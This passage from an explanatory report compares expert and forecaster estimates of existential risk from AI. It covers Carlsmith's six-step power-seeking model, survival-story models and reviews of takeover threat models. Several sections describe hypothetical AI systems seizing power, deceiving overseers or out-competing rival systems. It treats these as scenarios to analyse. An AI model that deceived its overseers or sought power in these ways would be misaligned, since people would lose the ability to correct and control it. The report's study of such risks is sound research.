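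The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

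Taken together, the sceptics' answers suggest that humans will stay in charge for centuries after AI becomes better than them at nearly all valuable work. This may be the most important difference between the two groups. Some sceptics thought that AI would need physical abilities as well as intelligence to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Participants didn't necessarily think it would be bad for AI to take charge, so the date they expected this to happen isn't a forecast of catastrophe.

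The groups may also expect different catastrophes, even though their totals of 30% and 40% are similar. One person could be thinking mainly of extinction by misaligned AI, and another of a miserable society in which people misuse AI to control each other.

The two groups also disagreed about this century when the question included catastrophes that many people would survive. FRI asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The ratio between these medians is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the groups were still far from agreement.

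### Assuming fast or slow progress

In later surveys, FRI has separated some of the disagreement about how quickly AI will improve from disagreement about what will happen if it does. It launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Panellists don't have to debate an opponent, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

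The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. They did so for two versions of the near future. In the slow version, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid version, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median estimates:

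| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose two experts both accept the 2% and 10% figures for 2100, but one sees a 10% chance of rapid progress and the other an 80% chance. To keep things simple, suppose also that progress has to be either slow or rapid. Their overall estimates will be:

10% × 10% + 90% × 2% = 2.8%

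80% × 10% + 20% × 2% = 8.4%

If FRI asked only for an overall estimate, the second expert would seem three times as worried as the first. When FRI asks both to assume the same kind of progress, their estimates are identical. The second question leaves out their disagreement about what AI will be able to do in 2030, which will be resolved by then anyway.

Two people who imagine the same modest AI in 2030 may still expect very different systems in 2050, and their estimates for 2100 have to cover both the technology and its consequences. Panellists also disagreed about how society would respond. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. People who expect such warnings could give very different answers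 from people who expect AI to hide its intentions, even if they assume the same rate of progress.

The medians don't show how large these remaining differences are. Speed alone may not explain the fivefold difference between the two columns, because panellists could have assumed that rapid progress would come with weaker regulation or fiercer competition.

Panellists also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. Two people might therefore expect the same war but disagree about whether to blame it on AI.

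Superforecasters were at least as worried as experts about smaller disasters. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% among experts. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The disagreement in FRI's earlier projects was about far worse outcomes, and a forecaster can expect many of these smaller disasters without expecting any to become existential.

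The threshold of 10% of humanity also excludes harms that kill few people but could be permanent. For example, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, though a forecast for 2040 can't show whether those regimes would last.

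## Does breaking the risk into steps narrow the differences?

The cruxes in FRI's debates were mostly events that might make someone change their estimate. Another way to find the source of a disagreement is decomposition, which means dividing a pathway into steps, asking experts how likely each one is, and multiplying their answers. This hasn't brought estimates of the risk from misaligned AI closer together, but it has shown which steps experts disagree about, and that some people who agree about the total do so for opposite reasons.

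### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the risk of misaligned takeover into six claims about what will happen by 2070. The claims concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware), which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

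| Step | Claim | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
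| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is his estimate of the chance that AI will disempower humanity if alignment has turned out to be hard and misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. His overall estimate for disempowerment is 5.4%.

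Carlsmith's reasons also depend on these conditions. He gave high-impact failures a 65% probability partly because the previous steps already imply that people are building dangerous systems and feel tempted to use them. His main reasons for doubting that such failures would happen were that smaller accidents would have warned people by then, and that companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale.

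He did not put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high figures for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his total to more than 10%. His note gave no new figures for the steps, so it doesn't show what he had changed his mind about.

With so little evidence, a probability may not be the most useful thing to ask for. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) encourages policymakers to also use other tools for handling uncertainty.

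### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, asked other people to review a draft. Twelve of them allowed it to publish their comments, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Ten gave separate figures for Carlsmith's steps:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
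|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
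| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers were not a representative sample of any larger group. All but one of the reviews were public by October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the reviewers may have changed their minds since, especially about timelines.

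Fairly modest differences can multiply into a very large one. Kokotajlo gave every step a higher probability than Garfinkel did, but never by more than a factor of five. If you divide Kokotajlo's figure for each step by Garfinkel's and multiply the results, you get:

2.6 × 1.1 × 5 × 1.8 × 3.2 × 1.3 ≈ 107

The product of Kokotajlo's figures is therefore more than a hundred times Garfinkel's. The differences would have partly cancelled out if Kokotajlo had been more worried than Garfinkel about some steps and less worried about others.

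Wallace and the software engineer disagreed about the individual steps, but their differences cancelled out, and both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought it unlikely that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, but that major failures were almost certain if people built them and alignment was hard. The engineer thought people would almost certainly build them, but that warning signs would probably prevent major failures. If someone built an APS system tomorrow, only Wallace would have reason to become much more worried.

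Estimates differed most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, but only because of Thorstad. He gave these steps probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%, while nobody else in the table went below 15% and 20%. He doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent and wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence.

Among the other nine, estimates differed most on timelines and high-impact failures. The highest estimate was about nine times the lowest for each of these steps, about five times for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and no more than twice for incentives and catastrophe. Aschenbrenner gave the lowest estimate for catastrophe, 50%, because he thought the AI systems that took over might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones.

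### The superforecasters' estimates

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same six steps to a group of superforecasters. They first made estimates alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and finally updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
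|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems that are hard to align, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their medians for the last three steps multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his estimates. They apparently expected the technology to be dangerous but people to cope with it. Similarly, the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after AI had surpassed them.

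The largest difference was over disempowerment, where Carlsmith's estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. They also differed over whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that step as substantially a matter of ethics, and says this makes him less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. He lowered his overall estimate only somewhat in response to the project, because he did not find most of the written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions.

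Definitions also complicated these forecasts. One superforecaster gave two forecasts, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". The superforecasters as a group gave an 80% chance that APS systems would exist by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would. Carlsmith says these figures are compatible because the two terms are defined differently, though he isn't sure the difference is enough to justify so large a gap.

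Multiplying all six medians gives a risk of about 0.2%, a fifth of the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1%. This may just be because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's own product when people are worried about different steps. Estimating the risk step by step may also make it look smaller.

### Do more steps make the risk look smaller?

Critics of long arguments call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. One version of the criticism is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will handle AI competently. In that case, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. If governments are incompetent, each has a 90% chance. Without knowing which kind of government we will have, each step on its own has a 50% chance. Someone who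 multiplies those figures gets:

50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%

But this person's beliefs imply a much higher risk:

50% × (90%)³ + 50% × (10%)³ ≈ 36.5%

The mistake is to keep using 50% after the first step has happened. That step is evidence that governments are incompetent, so the probability should rise to 82% for the second step and 89% for the third. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right answer.

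People may also avoid giving any step a very high probability. If someone gives 90% to everything they are nearly sure of, a six-step argument comes out at 53% and a twelve-step version of the same argument at 28%.

Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers who raised such worries, gave figures for the six steps that multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. In its survey, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their step estimates gave a different answer from estimating the whole risk at once.

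Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. To check for them, he rewrote his argument with three steps instead of six, and then with every step phrased as good news. Both versions gave a risk of about 5%. He admits this isn't a strong test, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also points out that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do have many preconditions. Even if multiplying steps can mislead people, guessing the total may be no more accurate.

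A different objection is that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps don't. For instance, people might build APS systems without a strong incentive, out of scientific curiosity, or release one by accident. Carlsmith agrees that this makes his 5% a lower bound, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points. When he posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* online, a reader objected that he had treated the probability of his six steps as roughly the probability of any catastrophe from misaligned AI, which amounts to about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by any route.

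In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear and well reasoned but put the risk above 77%. He thought many things have to go right for humanity to survive, so Carlsmith had the argument backwards. Lifland similarly worried that asking how to avoid a catastrophe, instead of how to reach a state in which one is very unlikely, led reviewers to underestimate the risk.

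The disagreement over whether catastrophe or survival requires a series of steps matters a great deal to the estimated risk. Suppose someone gives each of four steps a 50% chance. The probability of catastrophe is 6% if catastrophe requires all four steps, and 94% if survival does. The arithmetic doesn't show which structure fits the world.

### Listing the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but in their model humanity needs only one thing to go right. They describe four possibilities:

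- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so powerful.
- Alignment: powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity, because its goals prevent it from doing so.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy humanity.

They compare these to four biased coins. Humanity keeps flipping until one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. Each probability is again conditional, so the figure for oversight is the chance that it works after the other three have failed. These are the results for some imaginary people:

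| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, breaking the risk into steps magnifies the disagreement. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the strong optimist is overconfident and that more moderate views imply a serious risk.

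This model is logically similar to Carlsmith's. Both require several conditions for a catastrophe, and anyone could turn "people build APS systems" into a survival story in which they don't. But the burden of proof falls on different people in the two models, as Cappelen and colleagues intended. A cautious person who gives only 20% to any specific claim about the future would get a risk of 0.006% from Carlsmith's six steps. With the four survival stories, the same person would give each story an 80% chance of failing and get a risk of 41%.

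Leaving out a route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's total too low, while leaving out a way to survive makes Cappelen and colleagues' total too high. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few odd cases, such as a future in which several misaligned AI systems are too busy fighting each other to destroy humanity. They count this as a form of oversight, and suggest that readers could add an "other" story.

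The two totals aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith asked about the years up to 2070 and Cappelen and colleagues considered the next few thousand years. Oversight is much harder to maintain over the longer period. If it had an independent 0.1% chance of failing each year, the probability of at least one failure in a thousand years would be 63%.

Cappelen and colleagues also deliberately leave out how AI would destroy humanity, so two people could agree on all four numbers and still expect different catastrophes.

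There are several reasonable ways to divide even a single pathway into steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground as Carlsmith, but it treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, while his alignment step combines them. Someone who thinks AI will often have the wrong goals but rarely seek power could say so directly using the review's steps.

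### From a chain to a network

A chain of steps doesn't show why the steps are related. In the example about governments, one belief affected all three steps. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built a model that can represent such connections as a network, in which the nodes are hypotheses and cruxes and the links show how they affect each other. The final nodes give the likelihood of various kinds of failure. The network builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. According to the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team drew on a literature review and discussions with experts, and its software can take probability estimates.

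The team did not begin by collecting those estimates. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking when human-level AI will arrive is unhelpful if people mean different things by the term or reject the concept. The team also wanted to separate disagreements about numbers from those about the network's structure. Two people who give superintelligence different chances of arriving by 2030 can use the same network with different figures. But if one thinks AI will be aligned by default and the other thinks almost no possible AI would be, they may not agree on what the network should contain.

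The team adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology, to find out how experts organise the subject. Participants group cards with terms from AI safety in whatever way seems useful to them and explain their choices aloud. They can add missing terms or put copies of a card in several piles. This could reveal, for example, that one expert thinks of deception as a problem with training and another as a problem with oversight.

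When the team described this method, it had tried it only on its own members and had not yet collected any probabilities. It also hadn't worked out how to summarise the results other than by discussing them at length. The published network therefore shows what people might disagree about, but not how many do.

### Panels that estimate one step at a time

Other researchers have used panels to put numbers on models of narrower risks. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, modelled criminals who break into a large company's computers. Their model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group makes per year, the chances of success at three stages, and the damage per successful attack.

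Their pilot study covered one stage, in which the criminals create and install malware. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI system able to solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

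The experts followed the IDEA protocol, giving private estimates before and after a discussion. They had only 15 minutes per puzzle. Seven people finished, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The other five thought that the AI systems of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

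The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. On the second-easiest puzzle, final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in one group and from 27% to 28% in the other. The first group thought many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought real attacks are much messier than puzzles. If Murray and colleagues had run only the second group, they would have found close agreement.

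Both groups had the same information about what AI could do but disagreed about what the puzzles showed. Murray and colleagues suggest that this kind of uncertainty may be greater than uncertainty about AI's abilities. Even a single narrow step can therefore contain a crux. The experts also made different assumptions about details such as how good the company's defences were and whether the AI could solve a puzzle every time.

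*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to whole risk models. Experts estimate each quantity at five levels of AI ability, in two rounds. A model with 30 quantities would need 150 estimates per round, so the experts work in their own time over a longer period.

A critic of this kind of modelling asked in 2026 why researchers don't just describe an AI system to experts and ask them how much harm it will do. Jakub Krys, who works on such models, replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. He added that an explicit model shows where the risk comes from, but he wasn't sure whether better estimates for each step made up for the errors introduced by combining them. His team's models treat the quantities they combine as independent, although profitable attacks would presumably attract more attackers. The team was taking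 a more qualitative approach to loss of control over AI, which is much closer to existential catastrophe than cybercrime is.

The critic did not see easier agreement as an advantage of the method. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. Multiplying the agreed figures would then produce one number from a model that most of the experts might reject.

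## Can reviews of the literature produce a shared list of pathways?

Experts need a list of pathways before they can compare them or estimate the probability of each step in one. The organisers of the 2020 survey picked the five scenarios most prominent at the time, but "other" received the highest median probability. In a systematic review, researchers instead use rules set in advance to search for everything published on a subject, then sort what they find. Reviews of AI threat models have found gaps in the literature, but reviewers keep sorting the same threat models into different categories.

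### Solving the Right Problem

*Solving the Right Problem* is the Existential Risk Observatory's attempt to catalogue existing threat models of existential risk from AI. The Observatory is working on it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, and MIT FutureTech, the group behind the AI Risk Repository. Their main research question is which threat models exist, and their second is how people have classified them. The team registered its protocol on the Open Science Framework, where researchers can file their plans before they start so that outsiders can check whether the plans later changed.

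The team searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Journals alone would not have been enough because some of the best-known threat models, including Christiano's two stories, first appeared as forum posts. The team includes documents that propose or substantially develop either a threat model, including its causes and pathways, or a way of classifying threat models. It excludes documents that only cite other people's threat models, that assume one while proposing a solution, or that discuss harms such as bias without connecting them to an existential catastrophe.

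These rules make sense for a catalogue, but they mean that the number of documents doesn't measure how popular a threat model is. A pathway that one person describes and 500 papers cite approvingly counts once, while an obscure pathway counts five times if five people each develop their own version of it.

Reviewers who choose a different outcome will also produce a different list. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, which excludes a permanent dictatorship. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) covers large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, whether or not they are existential. Its reviewers started with 1,781 documents, kept 86, and found 13 categories of risk.

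*Solving the Right Problem* has also asked experts to submit documents that its search missed. They can send book chapters, websites and blog posts, as long as each is public and has an identifiable author and a stable link. This tests whether the catalogue is complete but doesn't test whether experts agree with its contents.

It isn't a very precise test of completeness either. The team asks experts to check the list first and submit only what is missing. This saves everyone time, but the team won't learn how many of the documents the experts thought of were already there. If experts instead named 50 documents from memory and 45 were already on the list, that would suggest the search had found about 90% of the literature, or somewhat less, because famous documents are easier both to remember and to find.

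The requirement for a public document also leaves out pathways that researchers have in mind but haven't written about, like most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described in 2020.

According to *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, the Observatory wants to work towards consensus on pathways and the assumptions behind them once the review is complete. As of early October 2026, the three organisations do not appear to have published any results.

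Experts can share a list of risks and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Slattery and colleagues built the AI Risk Repository partly because researchers defined terms differently and had several names for the same problem. The Delphi panel that rated the repository's categories still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

### Seven takeover stories

Earlier reviewers looked at fewer threat models in more detail. Sam Clarke, one of the organisers of the 2020 survey, and his co-author Martin compared seven scenarios in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions about the future. They used three main variables to tell them apart:

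- Speed: do AI's abilities jump suddenly or improve bit by bit?
- Number: does one AI system take over, or do many?
- Goals: do the systems pursue the flawed objective that developers trained them on, or some other goal that they picked up during training?

If each variable has two values, there are eight combinations, and the seven scenarios, some of which come in more than one version, cover all but one. The missing combination is a sudden jump that produces many systems whose goals differ from their training objectives. The gap alone doesn't show whether this danger is neglected or implausible.

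Three of the scenarios unfold slowly and involve many systems with flawed objectives, but they differ in how flawed those objectives are. In Christiano's Part I, the objectives reflect enough of what people care about that killing everyone would show up as a failure. Clarke and Martin guessed that there was perhaps a 50% chance that AI would leave some humans alone. In Critch's "Production Web", the systems simply maximise output, and eventually use up the drinking water and oxygen that humans need. Someone who sorts goals into only two categories will miss this difference.

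### One team's shared threat model

The Google DeepMind team's 2022 review, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, classified threat models by their technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The two technical causes were specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system meets situations unlike those in training and competently pursues an unintended goal. The path could be an AI system seeking power, or complicated interactions between many systems that society depends on and can't easily stop.

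Five of the threat models, by Carlsmith, Christiano, Cotra, Ngo and Shah, involved both technical causes and a system that seeks power, as did the model that the team itself agreed on. The five are better evidence of agreement in the field than the team's own model, because most of their authors were not on the team, though Shah was. However, the team had looked mainly at popular writings that treated technical problems, rather than human decisions, as the main source of risk.

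The two reviews describe the same story in Christiano's Part II but emphasise different parts of it, so they classify it differently. Clarke and Martin classified it as a takeover by many systems, while the DeepMind team put it under power-seeking and not under interactions between systems. The team expected many AI systems in every realistic scenario, and used the interactions category only when the interactions themselves caused the harm.

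Other people found the team's categories hard to use or wanted different ones. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* (2023) offered a new classification because it considered the team's inadequate, saying it did not accurately capture the technical causes in some threat models. Someone who still endorsed the original categories later tried to classify a threat model in which an AI's honesty is hard to separate from its general abilities. They thought this threat model was probably specification gaming but could also be goal misgeneralisation.

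One reader doubted the shared threat model, in which an AI plans to gain power and deceives people to do so. The reader argued that training on human feedback can reward deception directly, so a catastrophe like Christiano's Part I requires fewer assumptions. A member of the team, speaking only for himself, guessed that if misalignment caused an existential catastrophe, the odds were about 20 to 1 in favour of explicit deception.

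The reader then explained that an AI might deceive itself first and then others, as people often do, and wasn't sure whether this counted as "explicit". The team member also found this plausible, but cared more about whether researchers could detect the problem by extracting what the AI knew. So they disagreed partly about where to draw the line between categories. They may still have disagreed about whether a catastrophe requires an AI that seeks power, or only businesses that keep using whatever is profitable.

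### Eight colleagues and 43 arguments

The same team had polled eight of its members about Yudkowsky's list of 43 arguments for expecting advanced AI to end in disaster. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports broad agreement that AI won't stop at human ability, and that a sufficiently intelligent unaligned system could easily take over. Most rejected Yudkowsky's claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", if that means a single drastic action by a small group to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The eight were divided about whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, and whether narrower AI systems could make that cooperation easier.

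Some of the agreement was about wording, as three members could accept much the same sentence while imagining different pathways. Yudkowsky's claim about takeover describes a system that becomes overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human infrastructure. One member agreed, but included systems that use human institutions for their own ends. Another pointed out that a lot depended on what "sufficiently high" intelligence meant. A third mostly agreed but probably rejected the way Yudkowsky expected the takeover to happen.

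Members also often agreed with an argument but not with its implications. For example, Yudkowsky argues that catching a moderately capable AI planning to kill us would not tell us how to build a more capable AI that doesn't plan to. Several members mostly agreed, but one thought the discovery would massively change the debate about AI risk. The organisers concluded that they should have asked members to rate each statement and its implications for the risk separately.

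If the eight had been drawn at random from the whole field, unanimity on a claim would have been fairly strong evidence that most researchers accept it. Even if 70% of the field accepted the claim, all eight would do so only about 6% of the time:

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

But colleagues are not a random sample, because they read and discuss the same documents, and someone who thinks the team's approach is hopeless will probably work elsewhere. Polling another eight people at DeepMind would do little to solve this. Agreement with a team at MIRI or a university that answered the same questions would be much more informative. The poll's organiser hoped other groups would repeat it, but later wrote that apparently none had, though a few people had asked for the template.

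### Seven dimensions

Clarke and Martin and the DeepMind team were mainly interested in misaligned AI. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin also covers misuse, environmental damage and war. Chin found earlier categories "fairly subjective", and the overviews the paper cites divide the danger into anywhere from two to six types. Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions:

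| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? |
| Competency | Does the harm come from what AI can do, or from its failures? |
| Entity | Does a human or an AI act? |
| Polarity | Does one AI cause the harm, or do several interact? |
| Linearity | Does one step lead simply to the next, or are there feedback loops? |
| Reach | Does the harm fall mainly on those involved, or on third parties? |
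| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? |

Chin then draws a flowchart for each of six risks, tracing an example from a hazard through an event to its consequences. The two methods can give different impressions of how similar two risks are. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks differ on only one dimension, because AI could carry out a cyberattack without a human. But the flowchart for weapons follows the design and release of a biological agent, while the one for cyberattacks has several possible targets. Checking customers' identities might help with both risks, but vaccines help only with the biological agent and backup power supplies only with cyberattacks.

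Chin's category of "gradual loss of control" combines two threat models. The paper defines it as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative catastrophe, which ends with a triggering event, but its flowchart shows gradual disempowerment, which needs no trigger. Chin's historical example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cut the value of US shares by almost $1 trillion before prices recovered within half an hour. The crash is much closer to the definition than to the flowchart.

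The main text and the summary table also differ on two of the seven dimensions for this risk. The text lists both competency and order as "variable", while the table lists the harm as coming from AI's abilities and as a direct effect. This may be a mistake, but it is hard to give one answer for a category that contains two stories.

Chin does not intend the six risks to be a complete list and gives no probabilities for any of them. Chin chose three of the six because leading AI companies already test for the relevant abilities.

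### Rivals, stages and levels of description

Here is how three published threat models compare on speed, number of systems, human intent and the point of no return:

| | Yudkowsky and Bostrom's superintelligence | Christiano's Part II | Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | Sudden jump | Gradual | Gradual |
| AI systems | One | Many | Many |
| Does anyone intend the catastrophe? | No | No | No |
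| Point of no return | When the system has improved itself far beyond human abilities | When many systems fail together, probably during a crisis | No clear moment |

An AI-enabled coup would differ from all three because someone intends to seize power, though they may not intend an existential catastrophe.

Two threat models are rivals if accepting one means giving up a belief that the other depends on. Someone who expects Part II to cause the first AI takeover would have to stop believing that AI improves gradually before accepting the superintelligence story instead. Part II requires time for society to become dependent on many AI systems, and there wouldn't be time if a single system became overwhelmingly powerful within days. The speed of AI progress is therefore evidence about which causal claim is right.

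Someone who believes in Part II could also accept gradual disempowerment. People might first lose their influence over the economy, and AI systems might then seize the remaining control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes links in both directions. Dependence on AI can leave institutions less able to prevent a catastrophe, and a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. The paper presents these links as possibilities that need investigation, not as established causes.

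The two dangers have different causes, since only Part II requires misaligned AI. This difference matters when deciding how to prevent each one, but both could exist in the same world.

The number of AI systems can change during a scenario. One scenario that Clarke and Martin compared begins with many systems across the economy. One system then buys more computing power, improves itself faster than the others and defeats them all. Reviewers will therefore count different numbers of systems depending on whether they look at the beginning or the end.

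Other differences are in the level of description. After a plane crash, one investigator might blame a cracked bolt and another the airline for skipping inspections. Similarly, "developers rewarded the wrong behaviour" explains how an AI got its goals, while "companies were racing each other" explains why they released it anyway. A review that lists these as separate pathways will make two researchers seem to disagree when they may have the same catastrophe in mind.

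### Merging and splitting categories

Reviewers can create or remove apparent disagreement just by choosing how detailed their categories are. Suppose four experts divide the risk among three pathways:

| Expert | One AI takes over | Many AIs take over | Human misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A and B disagree by 50 percentage points about each kind of takeover. If a reviewer merges the two kinds, A and B both give takeover 70% and misuse 30%, and seem to agree completely. Merging hides a disagreement that could affect what A and B would do, since A might want to watch the most advanced AI project closely, while B might worry more about systems spread throughout the economy.

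Merging has the opposite effect on C and D. With three categories, the gaps between their estimates are 20, 20 and 40 points, an average of about 27. After the merger, C gives takeover 60% and D gives it 20%, so both remaining gaps are 40 points. The average gap has grown by half, although neither expert has changed their mind.

Adding up the gaps instead of averaging them avoids this problem. The total stays at 80 points for C and D, and merging can never increase it. Merging can still reduce the total to zero, as it does for A and B.

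Categories can also affect how people interpret a real panel's answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news report on the MIT FutureTech Delphi study, says experts "scattered rather than agreed" when they named their top three concerns. Some of that scatter may have come from listing overlapping dangers separately.

Reviewers can reduce these problems by recording the steps of each threat model separately and publishing them along with the categories. Other researchers can then merge the detailed entries to suit their own questions, without going back to the original documents for details that the broad categories leave out.

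## Can researchers act together without sharing a threat model?

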